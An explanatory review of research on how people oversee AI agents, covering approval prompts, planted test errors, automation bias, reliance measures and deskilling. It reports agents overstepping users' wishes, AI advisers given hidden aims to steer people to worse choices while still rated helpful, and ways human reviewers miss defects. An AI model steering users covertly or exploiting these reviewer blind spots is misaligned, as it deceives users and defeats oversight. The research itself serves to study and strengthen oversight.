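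The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come less often and concern what the user wants to achieve, and a wrong plan wastes time in a way the user notices. However, people reject plans mainly because they want something different, which is not the same skill as noticing that a command will destroy data. The 39% rejection rate therefore shows that users can pay attention to an approval screen, but not that they would catch a dangerous plan.

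The tester study could understate or overstate how well developers catch mistakes in practice. A developer with real files at risk might look harder than the testers did. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes look like sensible problem-solving. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the study.

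Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those with the automated check. But the sessions were not assigned at random, so people who chose the check may differ from people who did not, and an AI model graded the sessions.

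The check also makes mistakes. In the earlier article, Anthropic reported that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. Some of those actions were included because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do catch real mistakes. Anthropic called the check arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given the testers' results, that advice may assume more careful reading than most users manage.

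### Planting things to find

Airports have the most experience with this problem, because almost no bag contains a bomb. Many use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat and learn at once whether it was planted. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. This makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback and lets airports score their performance. Under European Union rules, screeners who score too low must retrain.

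The scores are useful. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Scores became reasonably consistent after about 100 planted images, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of them.

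"Reasonably consistent" meant a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. The researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. Their formula for longer tests is r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁), where k is how many times longer the test becomes. If a test of 100 images has a reliability of 0.7, a screener would need about 170 images for 0.8 and nearly 390 for 0.9. By this standard, Anthropic's single planted command per person measures testers as a group quite well but gives almost no information about any one of them. A company that planted one harmless fake among every 50 prompts would need 5,000 prompts from a developer to reach 100 fakes.

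It is less certain whether planting fake targets improves detection. In the example of 1,000 agent actions, adding 30 fake dangerous ones would raise the share of correct flags from 8% to about 37%, if the reviewer's hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, so flagging would feel worthwhile again. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and the only one that worked was similar. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. But false alarms rose as well, so it may have changed how readily people reported a target more than their ability to detect one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

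Planted threats also have to look real, or screeners might learn to spot the fakes instead of real threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted images, and the screeners judged 34% to be flawed or implausible. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags. A typical fault was a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. A team that plants dangerous commands for developers would face the same difficulty, because real mistakes usually look plausible.

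### Breaks, pace and fewer prompts

European rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, probably on the basis of vigilance experiments rather than studies of baggage screening. Direct tests suggest the limit is stricter than necessary. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* reports that performance did not fall during a simulated hour of screening, with or without breaks, though breaks reduced distress. In a four-month field study, Buser and colleagues let 22 airport screeners work for up to an hour while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. The first group's hit rate on planted images fell with time only when the workload was high. But these screeners could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged about 35 minutes, so the study is weaker evidence about people who have to keep going.

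An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez supports the same conclusion. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, or one every 11 seconds, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. At a slower pace it held steady. For agent oversight, this suggests that limiting how fast prompts arrive might help more than a compulsory break, though neither is likely to make up for a hit rate that starts at 17%.

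Another approach is to ask people less often, about things that matter more. The low-prevalence effect and the 39% of plans that users reject are suggestive evidence for this, but not a trial of it. The arithmetic is clearer. When Anthropic first described Claude Code's automated check, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of overreaching ones. If it screened the 1,000 actions in the example and sent a person only what it blocked, that person would see about eight, half of them dangerous. This is close to the 50% prevalence at which radiologists and baggage searchers miss least.

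However, the person would never see the dangerous actions that the check let through, so she could correct its false alarms but not its misses. She could also undo a correct block by approving the action. Designers can make the check stricter. Its fast first stage, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. In the example, it would send her about 89 actions, only 5% of them dangerous, so she would again be looking for rare failures.

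## Deciding when to trust an AI's answer

When an automated check blocks a command and sends it to a person, she has to decide whether the check was right, but she doesn't have to find the problem herself. A doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis makes the same kind of judgment, and so does a rater who asks a chatbot whether an answer is true. Each of them can err by accepting a bad answer or rejecting a good one.

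In *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) named these mistakes for much simpler machines. Misuse is relying on automation more than it deserves, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They called the ordinary decision to switch a machine on or off "use". Disuse often follows false alarms, because operators who hear many of them start to ignore or disconnect the warning.

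John Lee and Katrina See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, traced both mistakes to trust. They treated trust as an attitude and reliance as behavior, and they called trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Trust that matches on average can still be wrong for particular tasks. Suppose an AI answers 95% of programming questions and 65% of tax questions correctly. A user who expects it to be right 80% of the time on both is correct on average, but will check too much code and too little tax advice. Lee and See therefore also asked whether a person's trust rises and falls with the machine's ability from one task to another.

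*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on trusting automation too much. Students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that watched the gauges and told them when to act. The students knew that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to mention something, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. This resembles the complacency of people who stop checking a reliable machine. But when the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, most students followed the aid even though the correct information was on the screen, which is a clear case of automation bias.

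Skill does not reliably prevent this. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated tool. Six readers is a small group, so the result is better evidence that experts can be affected than of how often they are.

### Measuring good reliance

Early researchers described inappropriate reliance more precisely than appropriate reliance. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decisions, points out that Lee and See gave examples of inappropriate reliance but did not define appropriate reliance. Researchers now usually say that a person relies on an AI appropriately if she can tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice and acts accordingly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) traces how studies have measured this.

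How often a person agrees with the AI is a poor measure, because she may have reached the same answer without it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore counts only cases where the two disagree at first. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates for this design in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

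relative AI reliance = times she changed a wrong answer to follow correct advice ÷ times she was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times she kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ times she was first right and the AI was wrong.

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Scoring well on both requires telling good advice from bad.

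This design probably makes people look a little better at deciding when to trust an AI than they are in practice. Participants must form a view before they see the AI's, which *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defends as a way to stop them anchoring on the AI's recommendation alone. Outside the laboratory, most people see the AI's answer before they have thought of their own.

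The two rates also determine whether a person and an AI achieve complementarity, which here means being more accurate together than either is alone. For example, on 100 yes-or-no questions, the person alone might get 70 right and the AI alone 80.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 10 |

On 30 of these questions the person and the AI disagree, and one of them is right. A person who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 90. If a is her AI reliance and s is her self-reliance, then

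team score = 60 + 20a + 10s.

Suppose she accepts 70% of the correct advice that she needs and resists half of the wrong advice. The team scores 60 + 14 + 5 = 79, which is nine points more than she scores alone and one point less than the AI scores alone. To beat the AI, she must gain more points by resisting its errors than she loses by rejecting its correct answers, so 10s must be greater than 20(1 − a). If she resists half of the wrong advice, she must accept more than 75% of the correct advice that she needs.

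Improving the AI makes this harder. Suppose it now gets 90 questions right, including 65 of the person's 70. Only she is right on five questions, and only the AI is right on 25. If she still resists half of the wrong advice, she must accept more than 90% of the correct advice for the team to beat the AI alone. With her old rates, the team would get 85 right, five fewer than the AI alone.

However, the score counts every mistake equally, and an overseer's job is usually to prevent the worst ones. Suppose the task is to judge whether each of 100 scripts is safe to run. A team that gets 79 right could be much better than an AI that gets 80 right, if the person stops a script the AI would have approved that wipes the backups. Complementarity is therefore a good test of whether a person improves average accuracy but a weak test of whether she makes a system safer.

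### Do people and AI do better together?

Most experiments have come out like the example. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, and results were better in tasks where people created something, such as a piece of writing.

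In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. They report 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. They express each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
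|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI outperforms about 70% of people without it. The negative figures mean that the person and the AI together did worse, on average, than the stronger of the two would have done alone.

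The second row rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a score for the AI alone, and the experiments that measured it may differ from the rest. The benchmark is also demanding, because when a person and an AI perform about equally, chance decides which of them scores higher in a given experiment, and the higher score becomes the benchmark. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers themselves at each step, and the results vary greatly. But the 2024 analysis, which people did by hand and which covered older AI systems, found the same pattern.

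The size of the gain depended on whether the person or the AI was better to begin with. In the 2026 analysis, people gained most from AI where the AI was stronger. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, the combination was more likely to beat either the person or the AI alone where the person was stronger, and that human involvement often lowered performance where the AI was stronger. These findings are compatible because a weaker person gains a lot by mostly following a stronger AI, but loses some of the AI's advantage each time she wrongly overrules it.

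Results were also better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this comparison is exploratory. The result offers limited reassurance about oversight. If the AI writes the code and a person writes the documentation, they may well produce more together without anyone checking the code.

### Explanations and forced thinking

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues tested whether an AI's explanations help people see when its reasoning is bad. Participants judged the tone of product reviews and answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI systems were about as accurate as the participants, which gives a team its best chance of beating both members. The teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to the gain and made people more likely to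 accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

An AI can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and finding the flaw may take as much work as answering the question. Many people will assume an answer is sound because it comes with an explanation.

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that AI systems that gave explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That need not contradict Bansal's result. In the example of 100 questions, suppose that explanations raise the person's acceptance of correct advice from 70% to 85% and cut her resistance to wrong advice from 50% to 30%. The team's score rises from 79 to 80, but she catches three of the AI's errors instead of five. The explanations would help an employer who wants more correct answers but hurt one who hired her to catch the AI's mistakes. Readers cannot separate these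 two effects in studies that report only final accuracy.

Another remedy is to make people think before they can rely on the AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) called designs that do this cognitive forcing functions. They asked participants to replace one ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. All three groups accepted wrong advice less often than people who simply received the suggestion with an explanation. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thought. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses its review screens by asking employees which they prefer will probably choose a less effective one.

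Later work has tried to get the same effect with less burden. Sander de Jong and colleagues (2025) used partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning to the user, and also reported less overreliance. These studies used short tasks with right answers, and participants worked with the AI for perhaps half an hour. The studies do not show whether people would still stop and think after a month of the same forced pauses.

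### Judgment calls without a right answer

The two reliance rates can be measured only when there is a correct answer to compare with. Much expert work has no single correct answer, because two competent people could reasonably choose differently. People who hand such work to an AI agent usually assume that they still make the important decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial that tests this assumption.

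Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, recruited 50 people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of policies and treatments. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had raised productivity and recommend whether to expand or end it. The task involved five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

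| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences in level between farms | Compare changes over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the programme | Expand it |

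For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly went against it. Participants did not know about the coin flip or the instructions.

On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's assigned option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. So about 86% of participants chose a given option when the agent favoured it, and about 14% did when it did not. This 72-percentage-point gap is a fair measure of how much the coin flip affected their choices.

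Many of these participants had no opinion to abandon. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent stated its preference before the participant took any position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Accepting a sensible suggestion is not a serious mistake when both answers are acceptable, especially for someone new to farming. The result is more troubling for people who had already taken a side. They switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option, 53 points more often than when it agreed with them. Forming a view first, as cognitive forcing requires, gave these experts only partial protection.

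The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and the trial was too small to distinguish it from chance (p = 0.069). But the earlier decisions feed into that recommendation. The four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent could therefore influence a policy decision without arguing for the policy.

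The participants' own accounts gave little sign of this. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Most remembered correctly which options they had chosen but not where their reasons had come from, so these analysts would sincerely have told a manager that they had used independent judgment.

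The researchers published their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis looks best once they have seen the data, and here they could have seen some of it. This is a weakness, but it could hardly have produced a 72-point gap between randomly assigned groups. It matters more for the smaller estimates. The 82% figure deserves more caution because it came from an exploratory analysis outside the plan.

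The agent in the trial was also more one-sided than usual, because the researchers had instructed it to argue for one option. But even with no assigned side, an agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If thousands of analysts consult the same model, they may reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation.

Taking the agent away would probably lead to more errors. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. Unless people were also randomly assigned to work without the agent, this comparison is weaker evidence than the coin flips. But the difference is large and suggests that the agent made the analyses sounder as well as less independent. A reviewer who looks only for errors would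 approve most of the analyses done with the agent without noticing that it had settled the open questions.

The researchers suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. The first idea looks more promising given how often committed participants switched sides, but the trial tested neither.

People do not reliably notice a dishonest adviser either. In a September 2026 experiment, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave AI advisers a hidden aim of steering people towards a worse choice. The 233 participants rated four options, such as fitness trackers or ways to handle a fight with a friend, before and after talking to an adviser. One option in each set was designed to be the best. The misaligned advisers raised the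 odds that participants preferred an inferior option about five- to eightfold. One of the two misaligned advisers had also been given established techniques of influence. In the financial scenarios, 79% of participants still called that adviser helpful, and 87% called the other one helpful. Satisfaction ratings, which companies often collect, would have missed most of the harm.

### Checking without finding the error

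Asking people how carefully they checked is therefore risky, and watching them check may not be much better. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how thorough and confident people feel. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the error.

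In one study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the supplied checks did not cover. Participants were told that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

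Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. Average confidence was only slightly higher when people had found the defect, so the ratings would not help a manager decide which work to recheck.

Behaviour was also a poor guide, because almost everyone did some checking. The researchers traced each of the 71 cases to find where the checking failed.

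| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The most common failure was checking the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work would not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Fewer people failed at the later stages, although in five cases they produced the evidence and did not see what it meant.

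To review better, people therefore need an idea of what could go wrong. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People who found a defect spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and more of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Anyone relying on activity logs, which record keystrokes and clicks, could easily mistake such a reviewer for idle.

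Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The latter group had only six people, so this difference needs testing in a larger study. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their earlier work. One said that failing a task had made her suspect a trap, a suspicion that would be useful in a laboratory study with many planted errors but less so in an office where errors are rare.

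The tasks were short and the stakes low, and some participants said they would have checked more at work. The share of defects people found ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to code review in general. The gap between confidence and success is probably the more reliable finding, since it appeared in both halves of the study.

Records of real use mostly measure behavioural oversight. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied conversations with Claude from April and May 2026, using data that Anthropic had opened to outside researchers. More than half involved work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction, and they usually adapted what the AI produced instead of copying it. These findings are reassuring about how engaged people are, but many of Dissanayake's participants also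 prompted, tested and edited, and still handed over broken code.

Thorough checking also takes time that people could spend finishing the job. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less of the test, so an employer who judged by the amount completed would have ranked them lower.

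## Losing skill and awareness when the machine does the work

The experts in that data-science test could examine an agent's output because they knew how to do the work. People who supervise agents all day get less of that practice, and newcomers may never get it. Researchers who studied power stations and chemical plants worried about the same problem decades before AI could write code. An operator who only watches a system can lose track within minutes of what it is doing, and can lose the skill to run it over months or years.

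### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about process control. She wrote that designers often automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, but the operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

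Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Operators also forget how the plant behaves, because people remember best what they use often. And they usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than normal.

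Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to step in suddenly must act before working out the situation.

Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would lack those skills. Software companies may be in a similar position now, since most of the engineers who review AI-written code learned to program without AI.

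People cannot watch for rare faults for long, so plants rely on alarms, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. In 1987 an airliner crashed on take-off from Detroit, killing all but one of the people aboard, after the crew had not set the wings correctly and the warning system failed to alert them. David Kaber and Mica Endsley recount this crash in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), along with a near-disaster over the Pacific in which a Boeing 747's autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilots did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer do so, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they regained control.

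The irony Bainbridge considered more serious applies even to an alert, skilled operator. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. She cannot follow the computer's reasoning at its speed, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. Researchers on scalable oversight are trying to solve much the same problem.

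Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators if that was impossible. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Operators at one plant seem to have found their own remedy by switching the process to manual on night shifts when no managers were present. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

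### How much to automate

Bainbridge argued from scattered studies and did not say how much automation is too much. Researchers needed a scale to compare systems. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) divided any task into four stages that a machine can take over. An agent that clears old files from a server could take over each of these stages.

| Stage | The machine's part | Clearing old files |
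|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathers and filters information | Lists files that nobody has opened for a year |
| Information analysis | Works out what the information means | Identifies the files that no program uses |
| Decision and action selection | Chooses what to do | Proposes a command to delete them |
| Action implementation | Does it | Runs the command |

Each stage can also be automated to different degrees. At the third stage, for example, a machine might offer a list of options, act unless the person vetoes its choice, or decide without consulting anyone. A developer who answers permission prompts has handed over most of the first three stages and approves or rejects the action at the end.

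Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise, and varied how much control people kept. When the system failed, people who had been "out of the loop" took longer to make decisions. The delays were associated with low situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

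Later experiments varied the degree of automation more finely. In one by Kaber and Endsley, 30 students eliminated boxes moving across a screen, at ten levels of automation. The researchers sometimes froze the simulation to ask the students what was going on, and sometimes switched the automation off for a minute. Students eliminated the most boxes when the computer helped carry out their choices but left the strategy to them, and fewer when it also helped devise the strategy.

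In 2014, four researchers pooled 18 such experiments in a meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and measured how well that order matched the order of people's performance, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs of conditions where more automation went with better performance − pairs where it went with worse) ÷ all pairs.

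An experiment with three degrees of automation gives three pairs of conditions to compare. If performance was better with more automation in two pairs and worse in one, τ is 1/3.

While the automation worked, people tended to perform better with more of it (average correlation τ = 0.51 across 16 experiments). After it failed and they had to do the task by hand, those who had used more automation tended to perform worse (−0.34 across nine). The researchers compared this to felling trees, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29 across 11).

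The trade-off looked sharpest in the six experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. Across these, τ was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery, but the individual results suggest that only two of the six measured recovery. Across the whole set, more automation hurt recovery in five of the nine experiments that measured it and made no clear difference, or helped slightly, in the other four.

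Jamieson and Skraaning, who are sceptical of such scales, doubt that researchers can predict performance in complex workplaces from experiments like these, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Most of the experiments used students, although the three with expert participants did not show a different pattern. None of the experiments gave participants practice with failures beforehand, so they do not test Bainbridge's main remedy. Students who had just learned a task had little skill to lose, so the results are better evidence about awareness than about lasting loss of skill.

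### Experienced doctors without their AI

Evidence about skilled professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The 19 doctors had 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After introducing the AI, the centres turned it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

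The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The mix of patients also changed slightly. The later group was younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but included more men, which raises it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of detection were still 31% lower. Workload is harder to rule out. In comments published by Science Media Centre España (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

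Three months also seems too short for people with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. If the AI did cause the drop, a change of habit is more plausible, such as searching less thoroughly because the machine usually marks the growths. The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, so the extra misses may have been mostly less serious growths.

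Even a change of habit would affect estimates of the AI's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If a clinic saw that gain, and its doctors' rate without AI also fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, they would find adenomas in about 36.5% of examinations with AI. If they used AI in half of their examinations, their overall rate would be about 29%, barely above the 28.4% they achieved before they had it. A trial comparing examinations with and without AI after the habit had formed would show a benefit of about 14 points.

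### Learning with AI help

People who are still learning a skill may never acquire it if AI does the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn something new with or without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it (p = 0.010) and did not finish significantly faster. People who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

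*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a study in which the 29 participants with AI averaged 89% on a coding assessment and the 26 without it averaged 69%. But the group without AI did better on a quiz about the content, both immediately and later. Right after the session, 85% of them could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 48% of the AI group. Remembering a line does not show that someone understands the program, but people who do not remember what they submitted will probably struggle to explain why it broke.

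The difference was smaller for logic puzzles. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people could ask for AI help in the second of three phases. In the third phase, without AI, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute and the others solved 3.86. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have been more likely to do so. Employers can be more confident that people's scores with AI overstated how well they did alone afterwards.

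Some AI tools teach better than others. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a preregistered trial in which 54 people learned programming with one of three AI systems. The first was an ordinary chatbot, and the second acted as a teacher and would not give complete solutions. The third followed the same rule, but added a workbench where learners could write, run and debug code, and required them to solve a problem independently before advancing. Learners with the workbench gained most, whether their starting knowledge was above or below the median. Every group had AI, so the trial does not show that any of them learned more than they would have without it.

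There is also weak evidence that people can use agents heavily and still supervise them well. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than newcomers do, and experience with agents made no measurable difference to whether Dissanayake's participants found silent defects. Neither result comes from following the same people over time, and people who kept their skills may be more likely to keep using agents.

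### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while also approving actions, following a long stream of output and foreseeing consequences. They argue that this oversight weakens the overseer, who loses the skill and awareness needed to judge the work as she hands over more of it.

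Training AI systems on user approval can create a feedback loop that the industrial plants Bainbridge described did not have. A tired user approves a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the developer treats approval as a sign of success, training may push the model towards confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users then check even less. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment in which the whole loop occurs.

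The slogan also overstates the evidence. The studies of learners and doctors suggest that people lose skill, or fail to gain it, when a machine does the task, but they do not show that checking a machine's work is harmful in itself. An engineer who reads an agent's code closely and rewrites the bad parts, instead of just clicking "approve", is still practising.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect the problem to be harder with agents. Their other evidence is weaker, since it includes users' own accounts of losing focus and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI.

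They propose six groups of remedies, and researchers have tested some of them in other settings.

| Group | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's | People accepted less wrong advice about meals, but many analysts in the farming trial still switched sides |
| Decision design | An automated check screens actions first | Anthropic's check stopped far more planted dangerous commands than its testers did |
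| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors show whether a reviewer is still looking | Airport screeners' scores on planted images predict how they do in covert tests |
| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the task without AI | The Polish doctors did many examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation | Breaks reduced airport screeners' distress but did not improve detection in a simulated hour |
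| Role design | The reviewer does not benefit from approving | An argument about incentives |

Mitchell and colleagues also make two new proposals, to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise and whether an agent's style changes as its user tires.

The result is discouraging for unaided practice, which is Bainbridge's first remedy. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of a task, and the Polish centres did roughly that by switching the AI off on some days. But the centres did not design those days as training, and doctors might have kept up their detection rate if they had received feedback on what they missed.

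Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if designers deliberately made it fail more often. A company that plants errors in an agent's work could limit this loss of trust by revealing each one immediately, as airports do.

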